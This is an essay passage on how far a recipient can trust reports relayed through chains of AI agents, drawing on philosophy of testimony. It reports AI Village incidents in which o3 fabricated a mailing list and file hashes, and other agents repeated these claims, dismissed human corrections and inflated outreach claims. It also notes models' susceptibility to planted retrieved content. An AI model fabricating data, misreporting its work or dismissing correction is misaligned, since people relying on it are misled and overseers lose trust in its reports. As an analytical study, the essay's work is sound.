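# How much to trust a report that has passed through a chain of AI systems

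## What it means for one AI system to rely on another's report

Much of the work people give to AI now goes to several language models at once. Developers set them up as agents, which can take actions such as opening files or sending email, and the agents pass messages to one another. One may read a source while another summarizes it and a third decides what to do. An agent that acts on such a message is in much the same position as a person who acts on hearsay, which raises the old philosophical question of what entitles the final recipient to believe a report. Marchal, Chan and colleagues call an answer "paramount" in the Google DeepMind paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), since people may increasingly learn things from agents that in turn deal with other agents.

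Such reliance went wrong in the AI Village, a project in which the research initiative AI Digest gives agents from several companies a computer each, internet access and a shared group chat. In May and June 2025, four of the agents were trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several humans repeatedly told them that the file had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, and got the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk.

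According to AI Digest, o3 often invented things, and the other agents tended to take its statements at face value and write them into memory, the notes that each agent reads at the start of its next session. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes an organizer's message to the agents about a related belief, that their signup form had received responses and lost them: "One of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it". The same page also says that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes, digital fingerprints computed from a file's contents, for files that were not there. That detail is also a relayed report, since it comes from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a warning that it might contain inaccuracies.

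Every agent spent more than eight hours on the search. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, adds that o3 habitually produced placeholder data when it could not find the real thing and then forgot that the data was fake. The organizers eventually removed it. Newer models did better (GPT-5.2 had not invented resources in this way by the end of 2025), and Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", not controlled measurements. The episode therefore shows that one agent's invention can become every agent's belief, but not how often that happens.

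### A chain from a paper to a decision

Suppose an engineer at a seaside water plant asks an AI system whether a new pipe coating is worth buying. One model, the *orchestrator*, divides up the task and gives a paper about the coating to a *subagent*, a model that does one part of the work and reports back. The subagent takes notes on the paper, another model condenses the notes into a short summary, and the orchestrator writes its answer from the summary. The engineer then acts on that answer. The paper reports that coated pipe lost 18 percent less metal to corrosion than bare pipe over six months. The trial used 40 samples, all in fresh water, and the paper describes the result as preliminary.

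The models form a *chain*, a sequence of agents in which each one after the first reports what it received from the one before. A *link* is one agent in the chain, together with its act of receiving and passing on a report. The subagent is the *originator*, because it read the source, and the engineer is the *recipient*, who must decide what to believe. The recipient can also be another agent. A *handoff* is the message that one agent passes to the next, with anything attached to it. This chain has three handoffs, and the engineer sees the last one.

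Each report in the chain is *testimony*, a statement that a speaker offers as true and that a hearer may rely on without having observed the matter firsthand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the word for any case of one person telling another something. Whether a machine can testify is disputed. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis, notes that definitions usually require the speaker to intend to communicate, and that present AI systems probably have no such intentions. Whether they have justified beliefs is also disputed. Marchal and colleagues set that question aside and look at what the systems do, which seems the right choice for judging a chain, because the engineer needs to know whether to rely on the answer whether or not the orchestrator has a mind. In this report, likewise, an agent "believes" a claim if it treats the claim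 as true in what it writes and does next.

The paper is also testimony from its human authors, so a claim copied word for word through a chain of AI systems is still no more reliable than the paper.

### Why the recipient sees only the last message

A language model can work with only so much text at a time, and developers use subagents partly to save that space. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for a kit for building agents, a subagent runs in its own conversation. It may open dozens of files there, but the searches and intermediate results stay in that conversation, and "only its final message returns to the parent". The parent, or orchestrator, may in turn summarize that message for the user, unless the developer instructs it to keep the wording.

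The orchestrator also passes little information to the subagent. A subagent normally receives only the parts of the orchestrator's conversation that the orchestrator writes into the prompt. If the prompt leaves out that the plant is by the sea, the subagent has no particular reason to note that the trial used fresh water.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examines chains of models doing financial analysis, in which each agent gets its predecessor's text with no confidence score, no access to the source documents and no record of where a claim came from. In its worked example, a model gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion, and the next agent calculates from it "an 8.3% YoY increase". Anyone with the accounts could have caught the wrong cost figure, but the error in the percentage is harder to catch because the reader must first work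 out which number it came from, and that number may no longer be in the message.

The missing material often still exists. With Anthropic's kit, for instance, a developer can pick out the messages a subagent produced along the way. But someone has to read them, which delegating was meant to avoid.

### How an agent differs from a gauge and from a witness

Agent software tends to treat a model's answer like an instrument reading. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how an agent usually calls a tool and the program records whatever comes back as an observation, even when the tool is a second language model behind the same interface as a sensor or a database query. In the paper's example, a language model acting as a "risk expert" answers "High risk", and the program stores that opinion just as it would store a temperature. Romanchuk and Bondar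 want developers to label tools by what they do. Observers report a state of the world, computations transform observations by fixed rules, and generators produce new statements. Under this scheme, a generator's output can never count as an observation.

The distinction is useful, but the rule looks too blunt. A subagent that read the coating paper and one that guessed from its title are both generators, but only the first one's notes carry any information about the paper. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) offers a finer test. It discusses models' reports about their own states, but its condition applies to testimony in general. A report is evidence for something only if that thing helped to produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining, for example, is not evidence about today's weather. For the subagent, the test is whether its notes would have been different if the coating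 paper had reported 5 percent instead of 18 and the prompt had stayed the same. If the subagent really read the paper, they should have been. o3's report of a mailing list could not have depended on the list, because there was no list. Passing the test is only a minimum, since a report can depend on the facts and still get them wrong.

A technician can calibrate a thermometer and then leave it alone because it responds to temperature the same way every time. How a chain of AI agents handles one report is an unreliable guide to how it will handle the next, because each agent writes a new text. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) lists what later agents may do to an early false claim when they reuse it: preserve, soften, correct, amplify, transform or replace it. Since they may correct it, a report need not get worse at every link.

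The habits people use to judge human witnesses don't carry over very well to AI systems either. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, observes that taking people at their word presupposes that they know what they are talking about and are being sincere. Readers also go by style, because a person who can write like a physicist usually knows some physics. A model can produce the style without the knowledge, so its style is much weaker evidence of what it knows.

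Unlike two human witnesses, two agents may be the same model running twice. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a developer can copy a model's weights (its learned numbers) and run many instances at once, and that agents often keep no memory from one session to the next. The same weights can also give different outputs for the same input. A model's good record is therefore some evidence that a new run will be reliable, but doesn't guarantee it.

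A witness also has a reputation to lose. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) considers markets where AI agents trade, and where an agent with a good reputation can either preserve it for future gains or exploit it by cheating now. Cheating becomes more attractive if whoever controls the agent can abandon its identity and easily create another. A subagent that exists for only one task has no future gains to protect. The AI Village is a partial exception, since each agent there kept one identity and one memory for months. o3 acquired a track record there, though it was the human organizers who acted on it.

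### Probability, justification and permission to act

The answer on the engineer's screen is that the coating reduces corrosion. She can ask how probable that is, whether she is justified in believing it, and whether she may act on it. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers.

Suppose that, in her experience, three in ten new coatings cut corrosion by a tenth or more. Her *prior*, the probability she would assign to the claim without the report, is then 30 percent. The report should raise that probability by an amount that depends on how much more likely the chain is to give this answer when the claim is true than when it is false.

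Justification depends on the hearer's reasons for believing a report. Reductionists hold that she needs her own reasons to think the report reliable, and that these can't rest on testimony; anti-reductionists hold that she may believe it by default. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states them, both views also require that she have no undefeated *defeaters*. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, and it is undefeated if no further reason defeats it in turn. So on either view, once humans told the Village agents that the file had never existed, the agents lost whatever justification they had, unless they had good grounds to discount the humans. Agents sometimes think they have such grounds. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes an incident in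 which Village agents hallucinated a document, searched for it for a day, and then interpreted the human correction as gaslighting. They had logs proving that they had searched, but these were not evidence that the document existed.

A claim can be probable even when the report adds no justification for believing it. If nearly every coating slows corrosion a little, then this one probably does too, even if the report saying so came through a chain the engineer knows is broken. She can also be justified in believing a report that turns out to be wrong, if the system she relied on is careful and has a good record and she ignored no warning.

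Permission to act depends on the stakes and on who has the authority. The engineer can reasonably order a test batch based on a claim she half believes. She should be more confident before recoating the whole plant, since a mistake there could take years to show. The orchestrator might have excellent reasons for the purchase and still lack the authority to place the order.

An experiment in *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) fed scripted false testimony to artificial actors in a simulated world. Actors set to trust the source took the falsehood into the beliefs they acted on, and those set to distrust it did not. The trusting actors made 5,455 attempts to act on the falsehood, and the world's own independent check refused every one. They still held the false belief and wasted effort on it, but the falsehood never entered the world's accepted history. A simulation can run such a check because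 it contains the facts about its own world. The engineer at the water plant asked about the coating because nobody there has the facts about it.

### Four ways a chain fails

A *mistake* is an error an agent makes without meaning to mislead, as when the subagent misreads a table and writes 81 percent instead of 18. *Loss of detail* happens when an agent passes on a true statement without a condition it needs, such as that the coating trial used fresh water. *Loss of doubt* happens when an agent passes on a claim without its uncertainty, so that a preliminary result is presented as an established one. *Deliberate deception* happens when an agent or an outsider puts a falsehood into the chain to mislead, for instance by planting it on a page the subagent will read.

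Leaving out "fresh water" may be the worst of these for the engineer, because every word of the answer would be true but it would still be wrong for a plant by the sea.

Real cases tend to mix them. Kozobarich describes how agents in the Village built a web tool that checks who qualifies for benefits and offered it to nonprofits. Heifer International, a charity, sent back a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents counted the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful and wrote a note in memory to include it in all later outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospects that the charity's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90 percent. Memory makes this kind of distortion easier because agents condense their notes when the file grows too long. One of them, Opus 4.5, said its memory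 "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle," so after enough rounds only the conclusion is left.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports that honest agents in a group sometimes kept relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left. A recipient who checks only whether the last sender is honest would find nothing wrong. Open intent to deceive was rare in the Village. Tekofsky reports that a review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning turned up 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. That count omits cases in which an agent fabricated something without writing down that it meant to.

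## Deciding whether to start from trust or from doubt

In one handoff from the water-plant example, a subagent that has read the coating paper tells the orchestrator that coated pipe lost 18 percent less metal to corrosion than bare pipe. The orchestrator has not opened the paper. It can treat the claim as true unless something looks wrong, or it can wait to accept it until it has some reason to think that this subagent reads papers accurately. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over which of these a person should do when told something. Their arguments are about people, and a few of them lead to quite different conclusions when the speaker is a language model.

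### The two conditions and where they come from

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a report reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, so a third party's recommendation counts only if the hearer has other grounds for trusting the third party. Anti-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe a report by default, until there is a reason for doubt that has not itself been overturned. Some of them, such as Goldberg and Henderson, add that the hearer must watch for reasons to doubt. An orchestrator that would have accepted any figure from its subagent would fail this stricter version, even if the figure it received was right.

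Whether we start from trust or from doubt, an unanswered reason to doubt a report rules out believing it. The two views therefore disagree only about reports with no visible problems, and many false reports are like that.

Philosophers usually trace reductionism to David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748, reprinted in 1910). Hume held that nobody can see a necessary connection between a report and the fact it reports. People trust testimony because they have found that facts usually match it, and their trust should vary with the record. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred to one gives fairly strong assurance. Hume thought experience also shows that witnesses' memories hold up to a degree, that they are commonly inclined to tell the truth, and that they feel shame when caught in a falsehood. Without these qualities,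 he wrote, "we should never repose the least confidence in human testimony". His grounds for suspicion include witnesses who contradict each other, who have an interest in what they affirm, or who speak with hesitation or too much vehemence.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that trust comes first and experience then limits it. In the chapter on testimony in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two natural principles. The first is a propensity to speak the truth. He says even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie, because people need a motive to lie but not to tell the truth. The second is a disposition to believe what people say. As evidence, he points to small children, who would be the most sceptical people alive if trust came from reasoning and experience. He adds that without this disposition people would have to examine every statement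 before accepting it, and most could justify believing less than a thousandth of what they hear.

Reid's default has limits. He says adults learn to suspect some testimony. He also says the number of witnesses, their character and their lack of a personal stake can make testimony far stronger than it is by nature.

### How much a reductionist has to know

Global reductionists think a hearer needs reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable, but it is hard to see how anyone could get them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of an objection by C. A. J. Coady, a hearer checks what Alice said by asking Bill, and checks Bill by asking Carly. Someone must then confirm that Carly is reliable. If Alice or Bill does it, the checking is circular, and if a fourth person does it, a regress begins. An orchestrator that checks one subagent by asking another begins the same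 process, because the second subagent's reliability also needs to be confirmed.

A hearer could check the facts personally, but nobody has time to check many. Coady, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, points out that people have not observed the geography of the world for themselves, or a fair sample of their country's laws, or the evidence that the lights in the sky are distant bodies. Elizabeth Fricker objects that "testimony in general" is too mixed a category to have one level of reliability. For example, people are very good at reporting what music they like and much worse on politics. That seems at least as true of language models. Copying a figure from an open document and recalling one from training are different tasks, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

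Local reductionism, the more widely accepted version, avoids most of this. On this view, the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Someone whose friend reports getting a puppy can rely on having seen for themselves that the friend's similar reports were true in the past. No third person has to vouch for the friend, so there is no regress.

Reductionism, the view that we need reasons to trust a report before we can gain knowledge from it, seems to deny young children this knowledge. A three-year-old has not confirmed enough of a parent's reports to have such reasons, yet learns from the parent all day. *On testimonial knowledge and its functions* (Croce, 2022) collects the replies. Some reductionists accept that small children don't get knowledge from testimony. Fricker treats them as an exception to a rule for adults. Others cite experiments suggesting that children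 can already tell accurate speakers from inaccurate ones. Croce considers the evidence inconclusive and leaves children out of the discussion.

An orchestrator at the start of a session may have no history with its subagent. Nearly all of its general knowledge comes from text that other people wrote, which is testimony, and so is a developer's statement in its prompt that the subagent is 97 percent accurate. A strict reductionist, who requires non-testimonial reasons for believing testimony, would have to say that such an orchestrator can't justifiably believe any subagent. A sensible solution is to let the developer supply those reasons. A developer who tested the subagent has non-testimonial reasons to rely on it, and the orchestrator carries out the developer's policy.

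In another standard objection, a traveller in an unfamiliar country asks a stranger the way to a hotel and is told it is three blocks down the road. The traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger but still seems entitled to start walking. Kenyon replies that the situation itself can supply reasons for trust even when the speaker is unknown. This helps when an orchestrator calls another company's agent for the first time, as long as the situation is informative. The orchestrator has much less reason to trust the answer when it asks the agent to judge a coating's long-term prospects than when it makes a low-risk request, such as counting the pages of an attached file.

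Michaelian and Shieber argue from findings in social psychology that people are also poor at telling when someone is lying or mistaken. If so, local reductionists, who seem to need hearers to be good at this, would have to conclude that people have much less justification than they suppose. Sperber, and Harris and colleagues, dispute the evidence. The objection also applies to anti-reductionists who want hearers to watch for defeaters, since watching helps little if hearers can't recognize the signs. The signs are even less reliable with models. Marchal and colleagues report that models tend to be overconfident in their answers, so Hume's advice to notice hesitation and vehemence is of little use with them.

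Some reductionists, including Lipton, answer all of these complaints differently. They say the hearer can ask what best explains the report. If the subagent mentions 40 samples and fresh water, the simplest explanation is that it found those details in the paper. This is a real reason to believe the report, and finding it takes little effort, but it is weak when the report comes from a model, because models can make up specific details. In the AI Village, for example, o3 reported specific hashes for files that were not there.

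### What a presumptive right lets in

The usual objection to anti-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. Fricker imagines a reader who finds an anonymous blog post on a random website and has no reason to doubt or believe it. Anti-reductionism allows the reader to believe the post because there is no reason to doubt it.

Jennifer Lackey imagines someone out walking who sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English, opens it, and reads that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the author's planet. The sentence is true and the author is reliable. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Lackey explains why believing it would still be irrational. Aliens might routinely deceive others. Their language might look exactly like English but use the negation sign to affirm things. The diary might be their science fiction. The finder can't rule out any of these possibilities, and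 has no grounds for thinking them less likely than an honest diary.

A first report from an unfamiliar model is somewhat like an alien's diary. The English is fluent, but the reader has no well-founded idea why the model produced those words. The likeness is only partial, because people now have considerable experience with language models and know some of their habits.

Croce thinks that anti-reductionists can answer the charge by appealing to defeaters, which come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the speaker's reliability. Ordinary knowledge of the world supplies many undercutting defeaters. A police investigator knows that witnesses may have something to hide and that stress distorts what they report. A recruiter knows that applicants have an incentive to exaggerate. Neither has a right to take the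 speaker's word, and anti-reductionism gives the right verdict without requiring positive reasons in every case. Croce also uses ordinary knowledge to defend reductionists against the charge of asking too much. A client whose accountant says that a deduction no longer exists already has some experience of accountants. A resident who learns the new recycling rules from a city clerk knows that clerks don't usually lie about such things. Since both theories can handle everyday cases, Croce doubts that such cases will settle the dispute.

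This defence is hard to apply to AI agents, because everyone knows that language models sometimes make things up. If that knowledge counts as an undercutting defeater, it applies to every report from every model, so the presumptive right never applies and the anti-reductionist has to ask for positive reasons after all. If it doesn't count, the right extends to a great many reports that are made up. Human fallibility doesn't usually count as a defeater, presumably because people are right often enough about ordinary things. Whether a model's fallibility counts must then depend on how often it is wrong about the kind of thing it is reporting, so the anti-reductionist needs much the same measurement as the reductionist.

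John Greco has proposed that the rule should depend on the purpose of the testimony. When a community takes in new information, as the investigator and the recruiter do, hearers need evidence. When it shares information it already has, as a teacher does in telling a class that France is in Europe, hearers may take the speaker's word. Developers might like this rule because they can define the boundary of an agent system much more sharply than anyone can define that of a human community. For example, they can treat claims from the open web as new information and entries in the system's own checked database as information it already has.

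Croce's counterexamples suggest that Greco's rule is still too simple. A poker host can take a new guest's word for her name, even though the information is new to everyone in the room. An oncologist needs grounds for trusting a surgeon's view that a patient can skip chemotherapy, even though both work in the same hospital. An estate agent hears from a colleague how people from some region like to negotiate, then phones her partner with the news. She is a receiver in one community and a gatekeeper for another, so under Greco's rule she should be both relaxed and strict about the same information. An orchestrator always has both roles, because it gathers reports from subagents and then answers a user.

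### Lackey's conditions on speaker and hearer

Lackey follows Hume in requiring the hearer to have positive reasons for accepting the report. She also requires the speaker to actually be reliable, a condition she credits to Reid because the hearer's reasoning, however good, cannot make the speaker reliable.

Lackey uses the alien diary to argue for the first condition. For the second, she describes to Marshall a hearer who has excellent reasons to trust a source. That source makes a rare mistake and recommends someone incompetent and insincere as an authority on wild birds. This person says that albatrosses, not condors, have the largest wingspan among wild birds. The claim is true, but the person came to believe it through wishful thinking. Lackey concludes that the hearer has good reasons for the belief but is not justified in holding it.

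Because the speaker carries part of the burden, the hearer's reasons can be weaker than reductionists demand. They only have to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and Lackey hopes that even young children can meet this standard. She describes three classes of reasons, each with a fairly direct use for agents. The first concerns the context, as when a listener is less critical at an astronomy lecture than at an astrology one. A subagent with the paper open is in a better context than one working from the title. The second concerns the kind of report. People need less reason to believe what someone had for dinner than what someone says about their own children's achievements. Similarly, an agent needs less reason to believe a subagent's report of the sample size than its account of how well it did the task. The third concerns the kind of speaker, as when people trust accountants about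 taxes but doubt politicians about their opponents.

Faulkner (2009), in a review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, argues that this isn't a mixture. A reductionist could also require the speaker to be reliable, since the hearer would still be treating testimony as one more sign of how things are. In Faulkner's view, testimony is special because it transmits knowledge someone already has, but Lackey denies that it must. Whether a report keeps its warrant through a second link depends partly on which of them is right. Faulkner may well be right about the label, but Lackey's two conditions are still useful to anyone building a system, because they can fail separately and different people may have to fix them. A subagent, like the alien, might be excellent while the orchestrator has no information about it. Or, like the bird expert, it might be no good despite a glowing entry in a directory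 of agents. Better prompts for the orchestrator won't fix the second problem.

### Reasons that are not more testimony

Reid observed that no sensible person thinks of "taking a man's own word for his honesty". If the subagent writes "I verified this figure against the paper", that is more testimony from the same speaker, so it can't be the independent reason a reductionist wants.

Many transparency proposals have the same problem. Marchal and colleagues want agents to supply an audit trail on request, listing the evidence for a conclusion, the tools used, the criteria for vetting sources and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. They also acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes out may be a plausible story for an answer it had already reached. An audit trail written by the subagent is therefore more testimony from the subagent, this time about how it reached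 its conclusion. The trail is still useful if it names a page the recipient can look up. Marchal and colleagues also suggest that agents sign their messages cryptographically, which would show who sent a message but not whether it is accurate.

A log is better evidence if something other than the subagent writes it. Suppose the program that runs the subagent records that the subagent opened the coating paper and loaded all eleven pages. That record shows that the subagent had the paper, but not that it read the right row of the table. Test results can settle more. If a coding subagent reports that all the tests pass, the orchestrator can run them itself, and then it hardly needs the report.

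Spot checks come closest to what Hume had in mind. A developer compares some of the subagent's past summaries with the papers and counts the errors. Learning much this way takes many checks. If errors fall at random, a subagent that misreports one paper in seven would still get through a check of twenty summaries without an error about one time in twenty. To rule out an error rate of 3% with the same confidence, the developer would need about a hundred checks without an error.

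Anyone who can open the papers can read them to find out whether the subagent reports them accurately. But the papers are testimony too, so to find out whether the coating works, the plant would eventually have to test some pipe.

### Whether models have anything like Reid's two principles

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid thought people are disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when a speaker doesn't deserve belief. He could therefore recommend trust as a starting point. Nothing guarantees that training gives a language model the same dispositions.

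AI models have something like a disposition to truthfulness. They learn from text that people wrote, most of it sincere if Reid is right about people, and developers then train them for honesty. Marchal and colleagues describe the results as "somewhat limited and brittle", despite notable progress. They also say that present agents are not explicitly truth-seeking, since an agent pursues accuracy mainly as a means to something else. For instance, it might check whether a citation exists because training rewarded answers with real citations.

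An instrumental interest in accuracy could still produce accurate reports, so this alone is no reason for distrust. Reid's argument that falsehood needs a motive raises a more serious problem. He expected lies to be rare because people are naturally inclined to tell the truth. But a model can write a false figure as easily as a true one, with nothing to gain by it, as o3 apparently did when it filled gaps with placeholder data, so Reid's reasoning doesn't apply. Falsehoods may still be rare for a particular model at a particular task, but people learn this the way Hume thought they learn to trust testimony, by checking reports and counting how many are false.

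Hume's own reasons for trusting testimony, which include people's memory and their shame at being caught in a lie, apply to AI agents only a little better. A subagent with the paper in front of it relies less on memory than a human witness does. It is harder to find a counterpart to shame, particularly in a subagent that exists for one task and has no reputation to protect. Marchal and colleagues note that human experts also face peer review and penalties for intellectual dishonesty. Developers would have to build equivalents for agents.

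Reid's second principle, credulity, clearly does have a counterpart in AI agents. The agents in the AI Village took o3's statements at face value for days. Reid thought that experience restrains credulity as children grow up, but an agent that remembers nothing from earlier sessions can't learn whom to doubt. It may remain as credulous as a small child for as long as anyone uses it.

On whether models can tell when to doubt, Marchal and colleagues say that current models are still highly susceptible to misleading material planted in the documents they retrieve. They want developers to test whether an agent can judge how trustworthy other agents are, because current evaluations mainly measure whether its claims match its sources and its citations are correct. If this is right, models are more inclined to believe than other models are to tell the truth, whereas Reid's case for default trust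 requires those two inclinations to match.

### Whether a model's report is testimony or an instrument reading

So far we have treated the subagent as a speaker. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day language models can't assert anything. In the paper's technical sense, to assert something is to pass on knowledge as people do when things go well, by giving their word as part of a joint inquiry.

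The argument runs as follows. A cooperative speaker needs what Almotahari calls "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to the other party's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. Language models are incapable of it, so they can't speak cooperatively. Asserting requires that ability, so models can't assert.

Almotahari's argument that models lack this respect starts from what people owe them. In a joint undertaking, someone who is shown respect is obliged to return it, because otherwise they are free-riding. A person who walks away while someone else is in mid-sentence owes an explanation or an apology, but a person who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. If the chatbot had anything like discursive respect for the user, the user would owe it some in return, so Almotahari concludes that it has none.

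This step looks doubtful. Something might reliably take its partner's goal into account and still be incapable of being wronged, for instance because nothing can make it better or worse off. Nobody would then owe it anything, but it would still have the disposition. Almotahari answers that a disposition that creates no obligation lacks the significance of real respect, and so isn't real respect. That may save the argument, but it makes the argument less relevant to the orchestrator, whose decision depends on whether the subagent reliably gets things right for it.

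Freiman and Miller take the other side. If an employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion, they ask, why isn't the same announcement an assertion when a computer makes it? It has the same function, and listeners seem to learn from it for the same reason. Almotahari denies that the reason is the same, because cooperation is part of why listeners learn from a human. Marchal and colleagues are closer to Freiman and Miller. They follow a reliabilist view, on which a system that reliably tracks the truth can give justified outputs without having intentions or understanding truth.

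Both camps agree that people can learn things from models. Almotahari suggests that a model may be like a reliable clock, and borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell people things, and indicators, which people can learn things from. The paper also compares models to macaques, which pass on information by reliable signalling without assuring anyone that it is true.

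Strictly speaking, Almotahari is right that the argument is neutral between reductionism and anti-reductionism, because the argument concerns speakers and the two theories concern hearers. But the presumptive right that anti-reductionists give hearers is a right to believe testimony. If the subagent's report isn't testimony, the orchestrator can't claim that right and needs evidence that the reports match the facts, as anyone would before relying on a gauge. Trusting one's own eyes by default supports only the belief that the gauge shows 18, not the belief that 18 is accurate. So anyone who thinks of models as instruments has to behave like a reductionist towards them, whichever theory they hold about people.

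On the instrument view, motives also stop mattering, and the main worry becomes use outside the range of the tests. A subagent tested on short papers in English may do badly with a long one in German. An instrument with a known bias is still usable. Lackey gives the example of Bertha, whose brain lesion makes her mistake each kind of animal for another. Her surgeon has altered her speech so that she misreports her beliefs in exactly the way that cancels the error, so everything she says about animals is correct, though she believes none of it. Lackey counts Bertha's statements as testimony because, in Lackey's view, people learn from one another's words, not states of mind. Faulkner replies that a listener could learn from Bertha only by treating her as a thermometer. Under either description, the orchestrator can work with a subagent that has a known bias. If it knows that a subagent always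 leaves out the test conditions, it can ask for them separately.

An instrument can't vouch for its reading or answer for it afterwards, and some philosophers think doing so is the whole point of telling someone something.

### What each starting point costs

A builder who sides with the anti-reductionists lets the orchestrator accept reports by default and puts the effort into alarms, such as a rule that flags contradictions, missing sources or figures outside a plausible range. This takes little time or compute, and with a good subagent it will usually work. But the orchestrator will also accept any false report that sets off no alarm, such as one where the subagent wrote 18 percent and the figure in the paper was 8.

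A reductionist builder tests the subagent before relying on it. Testing takes work, and the orchestrator has to do without some true reports in the meantime. The results also go out of date when the developer changes the model, the prompt or the kind of document. Lackey's view requires the recipient to have less evidence, but someone still has to keep the subagent reliable and give the orchestrator evidence that it is. When two companies are involved, each can easily assume the other is doing this.

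Doubt seems the better starting point with models, even for someone who would start from trust with people. The main complaint against reductionism, that it requires too much of hearers, is much weaker for models. A developer can have a subagent summarize a hundred papers the developer already knows and count the mistakes, whereas a traveller can't test a stranger by asking for directions to a hundred known hotels before asking about an unfamiliar one. Reid's reason for trusting by default is also weaker for models, as long as writing a falsehood takes them no extra effort.

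You can start from doubt without running the full test for every use. If the engineer only wants a list of coatings to read about, a wrong entry wastes an hour of her time, and she can let the orchestrator accept the subagent's answer without checking it. But she should want the hundred papers before she recoats the plant.

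## Deciding whether a second-hand report can be as good as the first

The engineer at the water plant is three handoffs away from the subagent that read the coating paper, and sees only the orchestrator's answer. Even if she trusts the orchestrator, she might wonder whether she has as much reason to believe "18 percent less metal lost" as the subagent did with the paper open. Some philosophers think she can. Others, going back at least to John Locke in the seventeenth century, think a report becomes weaker evidence with each retelling.

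### What a speaker can pass on

On the *transmission view*, testimony passes on knowledge but never creates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits this into two claims. The sufficiency claim is that if a speaker knows something, and a hearer believes it on the speaker's word and has no unanswered reason to doubt it, then the hearer knows it too. The necessity claim is that the hearer can know it from the speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare the hearer to someone who has run up a bar tab without any money and needs a friend who has cash to pay it.

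Supporters often compare testimony to memory. People can't know something by remembering it if they never knew it, and likewise they can't come to know it from someone who doesn't know it.

The sufficiency claim applies at every link, so knowledge can pass down a long chain. If the subagent knows the figure, so do the summarizing model, the orchestrator and the engineer, provided that each believes what it receives and has no reason for doubt. The necessity claim limits what the chain can pass on. The philosopher Michael Dummett applied it to the first link, which must have known the thing itself for anyone further along to know it.

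But knowledge is a minimum standard, and evidence of very different strength can meet it. The engineer might know that the coating works and still have weaker grounds than the subagent had. Her belief would be as good only if the subagent's grounds reached her intact.

### Burge on justification held further up the chain

Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that a second-hand report can be as good as the first. He begins with Descartes's observation that someone who reaches the end of a long proof can know that the last step connects with the first without seeing all the steps at once, because they remember going through them. Memory keeps the earlier results available without being an extra premise in the proof. Burge thinks that taking someone's word can work the same way.

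*Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* (Malmgren, 2006) explains Burge's account of how a second-hand belief can be as well justified as the original. Burge divides *warrant*, which is whatever makes a belief justified, into two kinds. A justification consists of reasons the believer can access, whereas an entitlement is warrant that the believer may be unable to state or even understand. Hearers start with an entitlement to rely on their own understanding of what was said, and another to rely on the source's rationality. If nothing defeats these entitlements, Burge holds, hearers inherit whatever warrant the source has, at its original strength. For example, if a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true, the friend's entitlement to believe it rests on the proof, even though the friend can't reproduce any of it.

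In the same way, the engineer's belief would rest on the trial itself and its 40 samples, even if nobody mentioned the samples to her. This reasonably describes a chain in which everything has gone well. But she doesn't know whether it has, because a message that preserves the paper's support can look identical to one that lost it two links ago.

Burge's reason for relying on the source is also weak when the source is a language model. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Burge argues that an intelligible statement presented as true appears to come from a rational source, and that reason is a guide to truth. The encyclopedia objects that this does not address whether the source's faculties are working properly. The objection is especially strong for language models, because they can write intelligible sentences about papers they have not read.

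Malmgren raises a different objection to Burge, who has to say that the speaker's having said something merely causes the hearer's belief and is no part of the warrant for it. Malmgren argues that perceiving the words does contribute to the warrant. That seems right for the engineer, whose only reason to believe the 18 percent figure is that a certain message reached her from a certain system.

Literal inheritance also gives odd results when there are several speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two detectives investigating a theft. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing this, but if you had inherited both bodies of evidence, they would conflict about who did it and together would no longer support a single culprit.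 So a recipient's justification can't simply be the sum of all the evidence that earlier speakers had.

### A teacher who does not believe her own lesson

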